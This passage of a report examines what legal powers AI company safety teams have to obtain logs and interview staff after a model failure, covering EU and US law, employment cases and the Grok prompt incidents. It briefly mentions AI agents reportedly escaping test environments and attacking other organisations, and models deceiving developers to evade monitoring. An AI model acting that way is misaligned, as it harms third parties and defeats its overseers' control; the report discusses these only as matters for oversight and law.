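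However, the access is for the officer's own tasks, which concern data protection. An officer could investigate why an AI assistant gave out someone's home address, but would have no obvious reason to investigate why it explained how to make a toxic gas.

Article 38 also protects the officer's independence. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. But Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* points out that the officer can't give orders or enforce compliance. Article 38 doesn't require engineers to answer the officer's questions either. If they refuse, the officer can go to top management or consult the national data protection authority, which can fine the company.

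Authorities punish breaches of Article 38. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 over a conflict of interest, not a denial of access to records. The company's data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, so he had to monitor departments he ran. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. An AI company therefore risks a breach if it gives its head of safety these legal rights by also making them data protection officer, at least if the safety team helps decide which conversations the company keeps.

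### Compliance officers in investment firms

The broadest right to records is in EU financial law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires investment firms to have a permanent, independent compliance function that checks whether the firm follows the EU's rules on investment services. Under Article 22, the firm must ensure that this function has "the necessary authority, resources, expertise and access to all relevant information".

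"All relevant information" is much wider than personal data. It would include trading records, emails and internal reports, and arguably what employees know but haven't written down. A compliance officer can also cite the word "authority" to a trader who claims to be too busy. The regulation doesn't specify who decides what is relevant, but a firm that left the decision to the traders would have difficulty claiming that its compliance function was independent.

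Several other provisions support the right. The firm's management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer, and the compliance function reports directly to that body when it finds a significant risk that the firm will break the rules. Compliance staff may not take part in the activities they monitor, and the firm may not set their pay in a way that compromises their objectivity. A firm need not meet these last two conditions if it shows that they are disproportionate to its size and business, but it must still meet the condition on access.

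The same regulation requires many firms to have internal auditors, but its article on them doesn't mention access to information. Unlike compliance officers, who have a legal right of access, the auditors have to rely on their charter.

National financial regulators enforce the rule. In 2017, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed how all of them supervised compliance functions, and ESMA's *Follow-up report to the compliance function peer review* (2023) describes what they had since done about the problems it found. This regular supervision probably does as much as the rule's wording to ensure that compliance officers get access, because a regulator can ask them whether anyone has refused a request. Law firms also give practical advice on the rule. Matheson's *MiFID Compliance Function Assessment Checklist* (2026), for example, includes access to all relevant information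 among the points for a firm to check.

### Compliance officers at very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube and Google Search. Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each provider to set up a compliance function with "sufficient authority, stature and resources, as well as access to the management body".

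The article gives the head of compliance a right to be heard by the board but doesn't mention records. The head must be an independent senior manager, reports directly to the management body, and may warn it about risks or breaches. The company can't remove the head without that body's approval. Compliance officers could argue that they need records because they have to monitor compliance and ensure that the company identifies its risks. That argument is reasonable, but a manager can dispute it more easily than the plain words of the investment rule.

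The omission is odd because Article 37 of the same act requires platforms to give outside auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their oral or written questions. The compliance officers organise and supervise that audit, so they may be supervising an auditor's access to records that they have no express right to see themselves.

Some AI companies run platforms of this size, but the compliance function monitors their duties under the Digital Services Act and isn't a general safety team for their AI models.

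### The EU code of practice for AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make chemical weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how they can do so. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for managing these risks.

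A company that signs the code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, which can go to a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risks and of the response to serious incidents, which can go to executives such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring**, which can go to a chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or products.
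- **Assurance** to the board, or a similar independent body, that the process is adequate. This can go to a chief audit executive with an internal audit function, though Gomez and colleagues note that companies may choose other arrangements.

The code then requires the company to give the people with these responsibilities appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge".

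Treating information as a resource makes the right weaker than the one in the investment rule. Management bodies oversee how much each group gets, as they would a budget, and only have to make it appropriate for the risks. A company could give its risk officer monthly summaries and argue they were enough. Access also goes to people with an assigned responsibility, so a safety team should make sure the company's written allocation of responsibilities includes the team. Otherwise, the chief risk officer might have a claim to the records while the researchers who could interpret them have none.

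Commitment 9 may help investigators more, because it requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The first report is due 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed, so someone has to read the logs to write it. The code lets the company choose who reads them, and the product team could do the work itself.

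### Who signed, and what happens to companies that don't comply

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitments 8 and 9. Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed has made no promise to give anyone "access to information and knowledge". It must still obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

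The Commission has been able to enforce the act against these developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models and require changes. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice and these powers as a fallback.

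According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. A safety researcher who can't get records could use that channel to tell the regulator, which can demand the records itself. This could work well for a serious and lasting problem, but it is a drastic step for a researcher who just needs a log file within days.

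In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

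A dispute over the act's research exemption could matter a lot to safety teams. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the act covers such research. The code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but if the act doesn't apply to internal tests, the Commission will find it hard to punish a company for investigating incidents in those tests badly.

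### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the company's rules for internal use of its models among the required contents. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The company chooses those practices, so it could meet this requirement with a committee that has no access to logs.

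If a company promises its safety team access in the framework and then breaks that promise, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A safety team with some influence over the text should therefore try to get a sentence on access into it, although the possible penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the sentence out. The company can also change the framework later, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

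*Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To notice such deception, someone at the company would need access to its internal logs, but the law doesn't specify who should have it.

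SB 53 also requires an internal channel for anonymous reports from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is close to a definition of a safety team. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

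Employees can use the channel to send information to the board, but it doesn't give them access to any records. Someone who suspects a problem and can't check it has to report the suspicion and wait. The law also protects reports to certain people inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists "authorized investigators" among them, but the law doesn't require a company to appoint any. Employees can sue over retaliation, but they can't use this provision to sue for access to records. Those who win a retaliation suit can recover their attorney's fees, according to the official digest on Plural Policy, a website that tracks legislation.

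### New York's RAISE Act and bills in Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and her office gave January 1, 2027 as its effective date. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

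The 72-hour deadline may encourage companies to arrange access in advance, because it leaves little time to negotiate with the owner of a log system. But the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened. Poor access may delay that determination, so the rule could also reward a company for restricting its investigators.

At the federal level, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Neither the board nor the penalties would by itself give a company's staff access to its records. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people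 who report dangers and violations, but it wouldn't help them find the evidence. If Congress doesn't pass the two bills before they lapse in January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### How strong the rights are

| Law | Records | Answers from staff | Route to the board | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 38 | Personal data and how the company processes it | Not mentioned | Reports to the highest level of management | Data protection authorities, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher |
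| Investment firms, Article 22 | All relevant information | Arguably part of "information" | Direct reports on significant risks | National financial regulators |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Direct reports and warnings | European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | "Information and knowledge", as a resource | Not mentioned | Assurance goes to the board or a similar body | European Commission, through the AI Act |
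| SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Not mentioned | Staff reports reach directors quarterly | California's attorney general; employees, for retaliation |
| RAISE Act | No express right for staff | No express right for staff | No express right for staff | New York's attorney general |

Legislators could base most of a legal right of access for AI safety teams on existing law. The investment rule has the best wording on access to records, the Digital Services Act's rule for outside auditors has the best wording on asking questions, and the GDPR has the clearest ban on dismissing someone for doing their job. Legislators would also have to limit searches that target particular people, as a charter should.

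The investment rule may not work as well at an AI company. Investment firms need a licence and deal with their regulators regularly, so refusing a compliance officer access to records is risky. An AI company might treat the same rule as a formality until a regulator started checking.

### The day-38 investigation under these laws

Suppose the company in the day-38 example has signed the EU code, and the complaint the evaluator reads that day mentions that the user went to hospital with serious injuries. The company must then send the AI Office a first report within 15 days, by day 53. If the user had died, the report would be due by day 48, and a manager who took until day 43 to open the logs would have used half of the 10 days.

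The evaluator still can't overrule the manager, but can point out the deadline to the company's lawyers, who are likely to get a faster response. The code requires the company to keep its documentation of what it gathers about an incident for at least five years, but this doesn't cover logs that were deleted before anyone collected them. The company may give its best estimate of when the incident began.

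If the complaint doesn't mention an injury, the company may not have a serious incident to report, because the code's deadlines depend on actual harm. Other users may have been hurt, but the team would have to read the logs to find out. SB 53 is unlikely to help either, because gas in one kitchen wouldn't meet its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

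If the company were an investment firm and the fault concerned investment rules, its compliance officer could demand the logs on day 38, and the firm would breach the regulation by refusing. The AI company's data protection officer has a right to open the logs, but only to check on data protection. That officer can still advise that afternoon on whether the safety team may lawfully search the logs with names removed. If it may, the manager can no longer cite privacy as the reason for waiting until day 43.

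## Whether engineers can be made to cooperate

Even if they could read every log, the investigators in the day-38 example wouldn't know why an engineer loosened the filter unless they asked. A company can order its engineers to answer and fire those who refuse, but a safety team usually can't give that order itself. An engineer who fears dismissal may tell investigators as little as possible.

### Duty, discipline and legal force

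"Compelling" an engineer to answer can mean that a contract requires an answer, that the employer can punish a refusal, or that the state can. Courts, grand juries and many regulators can demand testimony, and people who withhold it risk fines or jail. A private company can require its engineers to answer and discipline those who refuse, but it has no legal power of its own to force them to talk. If an engineer would rather resign than answer, the company can do little except sue.

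Most US employees work "at will": the employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that isn't illegal, and they can leave just as freely. An employer can therefore fire someone for refusing to answer questions, even without a written duty to cooperate. Many companies write one anyway, partly because it helps them show that they dismissed someone "for cause".

That label can cost an employee a lot of money. In *Gilman v. Marsh & McLennan Cos* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered the case of two employees of the insurance broker Marsh. A man pleading guilty to rigging bids had named both as co-conspirators. Marsh's lawyers asked them for interviews and warned that the company would fire them if they refused. Both refused, and Marsh fired each the day after it learned of his refusal. They lost their unvested stock and severance pay. One had filed retirement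 papers the day before his interview, but the court ruled that this did not prevent his dismissal.

Under Delaware law, which governed the contracts, an employer has cause to dismiss someone who refuses a "direct, unequivocal, reasonable order". The judges found Marsh's order reasonable because the two men faced allegations of a crime committed at work that put the company in danger. An order to explain a change to a filter also seems reasonable, since explaining code is an ordinary part of an engineer's job. However, the court didn't consider a case in which nobody suspected wrongdoing.

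AI companies pay many of their engineers partly in stock, so the threat of dismissal for cause could be powerful. It is weaker against someone whose stock has already vested or who has an offer from a competitor.

### Who can give the order

Normally, only a company's lawyers, human resources staff, compliance staff and board can require employees to answer questions. Deutsche Bank required employees to "fully cooperate" with departments such as Compliance, Legal and Group Audit in investigations those departments handled, according to *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. A safety team not covered by such a policy has to rely on a department that is covered to require answers from engineers.

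Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, dated January 12, 2026, the company's response to a report can depend on whether it is classed as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. If someone makes a credible allegation of misconduct, an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, gathers documents and interviews the people involved. If someone escalates a concern about AI safety, Compliance reviews it with experts and may take it to senior leadership or a board committee. The policy says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It does not state a duty to answer questions in either case, though the company's employee handbooks may.

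OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a safety researcher could get a formal investigation by alleging that someone broke a policy intentionally. But the researcher may have no evidence of intent, and the allegation would make the engineers wary.

Staff who handle whistleblowing reports have broader powers at some companies. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the same answer, that these staff can open and conduct investigations independently, including into senior managers, and can hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI added that the whistleblowing staff may consult the company's own AI experts in confidence. Safety staff could take part in an investigation this way, but wouldn't lead it.

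The board could solve this most directly by adding the safety team to the list of departments with which employees must cooperate. If the board won't, the general counsel could agree in advance to respond to the team's requests within a day by instructing employees to cooperate. A cooperation clause in the team's charter, like those in some audit charters, would help more if it named the person who enforces it.

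### Whose privilege covers an interview

When lawyers run the interviews, the company can usually keep them confidential. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business. The chairman sent managers a questionnaire and told them to reply to the general counsel. Lawyers also interviewed employees. The US tax authority then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

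The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with one's lawyer confidential, protected what the employees had told the lawyers. A lower court had limited the privilege to people senior enough to direct the company's response. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-ranking employees often have the information a company's lawyers need.

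The privilege belongs to the company, so lawyers begin these interviews with an "Upjohn warning" that they represent only the company, and that the company may choose to share the employee's answers with the government or anyone else. The warning is fair to the employee, but an engineer who hears it may well stop talking and look for a lawyer.

Privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. The tax authority could still question Upjohn's employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. By the same reasoning, a safety team can ask an engineer why they changed a filter even if the lawyers have already asked. However, the engineer's answer to the team probably won't be privileged unless the team is working for the lawyers, so someone who sues the company might obtain it. This gives the lawyers a reason to ask the team to wait.

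Lawyers also have a reason to keep the findings to themselves, because wide circulation can weaken a company's claim to confidentiality. At Upjohn, only the general counsel and the outside lawyers saw the questionnaires and interview notes. After its 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One gave a forensic report to about 50 employees, several regulators and its accountants. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Lawyers who remember that case may not want to send a report on a harmful model to a large safety team.

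A safety team could then lose the most useful result of an investigation. The lawyers might learn that engineers routinely skip a slow test before release, advise the company on its liability, and never tell the people who designed the test. To avoid this, the company can run two inquiries. The lawyers assess liability under privilege, while the safety team works out the technical cause from the records and its own interviews. Plaintiffs might obtain the safety team's account, but the company needs one to fix the model. If the lawyers insist on a single inquiry, the safety team should get them to agree beforehand to share the technical facts.

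### When the government is behind the interview

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but it restrains the government, not private employers. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state investigators questioned police officers about fixing traffic tickets and warned them that they could lose their jobs for refusing to answer. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use the resulting statements against the officers in a criminal case, because a choice between one's livelihood and self-incrimination isn't free. An engineer at a private company faces a similar choice without the same protection. The two Marsh employees argued that their employer had acted for the state, but the Court of Appeals rejected the argument.

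A company's internal investigation can be treated as the government's own if the government steers it. In *Connolly*, US agencies were investigating whether Deutsche Bank traders had manipulated an important interest rate. One agency asked the bank to investigate itself "voluntarily", and the bank's outside lawyers spent five years and about $10 million doing so. Officials told the lawyers whom to interview and when. The lawyers interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, several times, and one lawyer later testified that an employee's choice was to "cooperate or find new employment, basically". Judge Colleen McMahon found, for the purposes of Black's motion, that the bank had compelled the interviews and that they were fairly attributable to the government.

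Black still lost the motion because the judge found that the prosecution hadn't improperly used his statements. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2022 on other grounds.

Aganga-Williams and Nabutovsky (2024), in *'Outsourcing' Ruling, 5 Years On*, found that the few courts to face the issue since *Connolly* had read that ruling narrowly. Many lawyers had expected it to change how companies investigate themselves. In a 2021 Wisconsin case, *United States v. Armbruster*, an employee handbook threatened "discipline up to and including termination" for failing to take part fully in an investigation. The court considered that threat too speculative to amount to compulsion. Deutsche Bank's policy in *Connolly* had nearly identical wording, but the lawyer's testimony in that case left no doubt about what would happen to someone who refused.

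Aganga-Williams and Nabutovsky advise companies to record their own reasons for investigating and to decide for themselves how and when to conduct interviews. An AI company answering a regulator's questions about an incident could easily follow this advice. *Connolly* mainly creates a risk for prosecutors, who may lose evidence. The case gives engineers no general right to stay silent and keep their jobs.

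### Representatives and gag orders

The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975) that US employees with a union can ask for a representative at an interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. The employer may then let the representative in, or drop the interview and decide without it. The National Labor Relations Board has changed its position more than once on whether employees without a union have this right, and in 2004 it decided that they don't. Few software engineers in the US belong to a union, so most would have to rely on the company's goodwill or hire their own lawyer.

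Investigators often want witnesses to keep interviews confidential so that witnesses don't coordinate their stories. Investigators can ask for discretion, but US law limits what they can forbid. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that KBR had witnesses sign in internal investigations. The form threatened them with discipline, including dismissal, if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC objected that this could deter people from reporting to the agency, though it knew of nobody whom the form had kept from doing so.

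OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2024. Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that anonymous employees told the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements discouraged them from reporting securities violations and required them to tell the company about any contact with regulators. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman that he was worried the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. OpenAI's 2026 policy lets staff report to outside authorities without notifying the company first. A safety team that asks engineers to keep an interview confidential should mention this exception every time.

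### Europe: staff messages and works councils

Most European countries require an employer to have a good reason for dismissing an established employee. Refusing to explain one's work may be such a reason, but the employer might have to defend the dismissal before a labour court, so dismissal is a slower and less certain threat than in the US.

European law also limits what investigators can read when an engineer won't talk. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a company asked an engineer in charge of sales to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. In 2007, it monitored the account for about a week and printed 45 pages of messages, including some to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It then fired him for personal use of company equipment. In 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to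 protect his private life.

The judges didn't ban monitoring but listed what national courts should examine, including whether the employer warned staff beforehand, how much it read, whether it had legitimate reasons, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An AI company should therefore tell its European staff in advance that it may search work messages after a serious failure. Investigators should start with the code history, which rarely contains anything about an engineer's private life, and search messages only for what it can't explain.

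In Germany, a works council may also have a say. Staff can elect one at any workplace with at least five employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A tool that searches staff messages would almost certainly qualify, and one that analyses who approved which changes might too. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, which can take months.

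A company with German engineers should negotiate an agreement on incident investigations with the works council before it needs one. The council may ask the company to promise not to use the results to discipline people for honest mistakes. The safety team should welcome that promise, because engineers may tell it more in interviews.

### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies try to learn from failures without compelling anyone to cooperate. In a blameless postmortem, the people involved in a failure write down what happened, when, and why their decisions seemed sensible at the time. Everyone assumes the others meant well and acted on the information they had, and the company promises not to punish people for what they reveal. John Allspaw popularised the method in a 2012 article about the online marketplace Etsy, and Google recommended it in its 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*.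 Both argued that engineers who expect punishment will hide the details others need to prevent a repeat.

The evidence from aviation is encouraging. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that fear had kept people quiet, but not how much safer flying became. The law also made it an offence not to report.

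The US has run a voluntary reporting scheme for pilots since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the regulator that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Engineers might similarly tell a safety team more because it can't discipline them, provided they trust it not to pass their names to someone who can.

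The evidence from software is weaker. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has found in surveys that teams whose members don't punish people for reporting bad news tend to deliver software faster and more reliably. But the surveys rely on people's accounts of their own teams, and managers may be more forgiving when little goes wrong.

The main objection to blameless inquiry is that it fails when someone has done something wrong on purpose. An engineer who deliberately hid a failed test has good reason to call it an oversight, and a promise of no punishment would reward the lie. Colleagues who followed the rules would resent the promise. The aviation schemes deal with this by excluding deliberate wrongdoing. An AI company can do the same and hand such cases to its lawyers, but engineers may then worry that the exception applies to them.

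A rule modelled on *Garrity* would reduce that worry. The company could promise not to use what an engineer tells the safety team to discipline that engineer, while keeping the right to use logs, test results and code history. It could still dismiss someone who hid a failed test if the records proved it. The promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or people who sue the company, and the safety team should explain this before an interview.

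This approach seems better than compulsion for most failures of AI models. Investigators usually need an engineer to volunteer things they wouldn't know to ask about, such as a workaround that everyone on the team uses. An engineer who is threatened into an interview can still leave the workaround out. Compulsion is more useful for a narrow question, such as who ordered a change, and for people who refuse to meet the investigators.

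### Protection for engineers who volunteer information

Companies often promise not to retaliate against employees who help an investigation. Google's code of conduct protects any worker who reports a possible violation or takes part in an investigation of one. OpenAI's policy also covers people who refuse to take part in misconduct, and anyone who retaliates can be dismissed. However, its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An engineer who admits to skipping a test could therefore get a poor review for skipping it, and might find it hard to show that the admission was the real reason.

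Such promises can also be hard to enforce. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, warns that internal policies create legally enforceable rights only if they explicitly provide for them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that reporting internally doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation, but it doesn't mean that most people who speak up face it. The share may be high simply because most people tell their employer before anyone else.

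Financial threats can also discourage people. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Altman had to back down from a policy that threatened to take back stock options from departing employees who didn't cooperate over their exit agreements. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who go public with information about risks after other channels have failed.

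Legal protection mostly covers people who report dangers or violations, as SB 53 does, and may not cover an engineer who only answers a colleague's questions about a bad update. A company that wants candid answers should put its promise of protection into employment contracts, where an engineer would have a better chance of enforcing it.

### The day-38 interviews

Suppose the company in the day-38 example has promised not to discipline engineers for what they tell the safety team, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. On day 39, the evaluator asks to speak to the engineer who rewrote the prompt and loosened the filter. The engineer's manager wants to wait until the fix is ready. The evaluator asks for half an hour instead of an afternoon, and the general counsel sends the manager a short note supporting the request.

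The engineer explains that customers had complained about the old filter blocking ordinary questions about cleaning products. The colleague who approved the changes had reviewed the prompt and the filter on different days and never tested them together. The code history shows both approvals but not the complaints or the lack of a combined test. The engineer might not have mentioned either if the interview had begun with a threat.

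On day 40, another evaluator mentions that a pre-release test had produced instructions for making the gas, and that the product manager had asked her to leave the result out of the release summary. Because this could be deliberate wrongdoing, the safety team saves the test result and the summary and takes the matter to the company's lawyers without questioning the product manager.

The lawyers interview the product manager on day 42, after an Upjohn warning. He can answer, resign, or refuse and probably lose his job. If he resigns, the company can't make him explain himself, though a court or regulator might later. If he works in Munich, the lawyers can search his messages only with a tool that the works council has accepted.

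Even if the safety team never sees the lawyers' notes, it can compare the test result with the release summary and establish that the people who approved the update didn't get the warning in writing. Whatever the product manager's motive was, the team can then recommend that evaluators send their results directly to whoever approves a release.

The support staff who handled the first complaints may work for an outside contractor, in which case their duties as employees are to the contractor. The AI company would have to ask the contractor to make them available, so it should make this a requirement of the supply contract before it needs their help.

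## Tracing changes through code history: xAI, Anthropic and Google

Engineers may refuse an interview, forget what they did or leave the company, but a dated record of their changes usually remains. xAI, Anthropic and Google have each published an account of how a change by their own staff made an AI model behave worse. Each company probably had a record of the change, but some investigators needed other evidence to find the cause or work out its effects.

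### What code history records

Most software teams keep their code in a version control system, usually Git. An engineer saves each change as a commit, which records the lines added and removed, the author, the time and a short note on the purpose. The review system keeps the reviewer's comments and approval. If a company stores its system prompts and filter settings the same way, an investigator can read the instructions a model had on any past day.

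A change may reach users long after its commit date. Companies often try a change on a small share of users first, or install it switched off and turn it on weeks later. Deployment records show which version ran where, when it started and which users got it. In the day-38 example, the looser filter setting might have sat unused in the code for a month before day 0, in which case an investigator who read only the commits from the week of day 0 would have missed it.

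A training run normally starts from a settings file that lists the data, the version of the code and the rules for scoring the model's answers. An investigator can compare the files for two runs line by line, but can rarely afford to repeat a large run to test the effect of one changed line.

With ordinary software, an investigator who has the complete history can find the change that caused a fault without understanding the code. The investigator tests the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, discards the half that can't contain the cause, and repeats. Ten tests are enough to search about a thousand commits, and Git has a built-in command for this. The method works reliably only if a single change caused the fault and a test can reliably detect it. Neither is a safe assumption with AI models, because a model's answers vary and several changes may do harm only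 in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its GPT-4o update.

### What leaves no trace

Some changes never enter the code history. If an engineer edits the live prompt through an administrator's page, the reviewed copy stays the same. Investigators should therefore compare the two versions and ask for the page's own log, if it keeps one. They also shouldn't trust a commit's author and date without checking them, because Git accepts whatever name and time the engineer's computer supplies. The server's record of which account uploaded the commit is better evidence.

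The code behind experiments is even easier to lose. A researcher might alter a script on a laptop, train a small model in an afternoon, and keep the model but not the script. If colleagues later build on that model, nobody can look up how the researcher made it.

The history also leaves out people who influenced a change without making it. If an executive asks an engineer to reword a prompt, the commit names only the engineer.

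### Grok's prompt in February 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI left the prompt open for users to read, according to Fortune (2025).

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had made the change without checking with anyone else at the company. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, that code reviewers had missed it, and that Musk was never involved. xAI reversed the change once users reported it.

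This account leaves it unclear how reviewers could have missed the change if the employee asked nobody for confirmation. A reviewer may have approved it without reading it properly, or it may have gone live before anyone looked. An investigator with the code history could find out by checking whether and when a reviewer approved the commit.

### Grok's prompt in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the company's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident".

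xAI said it had investigated thoroughly but didn't explain how it traced the change. A time that exact probably came from a commit, a deployment record or an administrator's log, any of which would normally identify an account as well. The company therefore probably knew within two days whose account had made the change, though somebody else could have been using it.

The company announced three remedies:

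- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The added checks deal most directly with what went wrong. Publishing the prompts is less useful against this kind of change, because someone who secretly edits the live prompt is unlikely to update the public copy. Publication does help outsiders scrutinise changes the company makes on purpose. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a dispute in July 2025 over new instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Stricter review wouldn't have prevented that dispute if xAI's reviewers agreed with the instructions.

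xAI gave no names, didn't publish the exact change, and didn't explain how it had got past the approval process, according to VentureBeat. It also didn't disclose what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Its statement doesn't identify the investigators or give a motive for the change.

These gaps matter because people already suspected political interference. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's answers began soon after its launch. A commit could show who typed the new instruction, but investigators would need messages and interviews to find out whether anyone else had asked for it. Grok's replies to users blamed "some rogue employee", but these replies aren't evidence because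 a chatbot can make up an explanation or repeat one from the news.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

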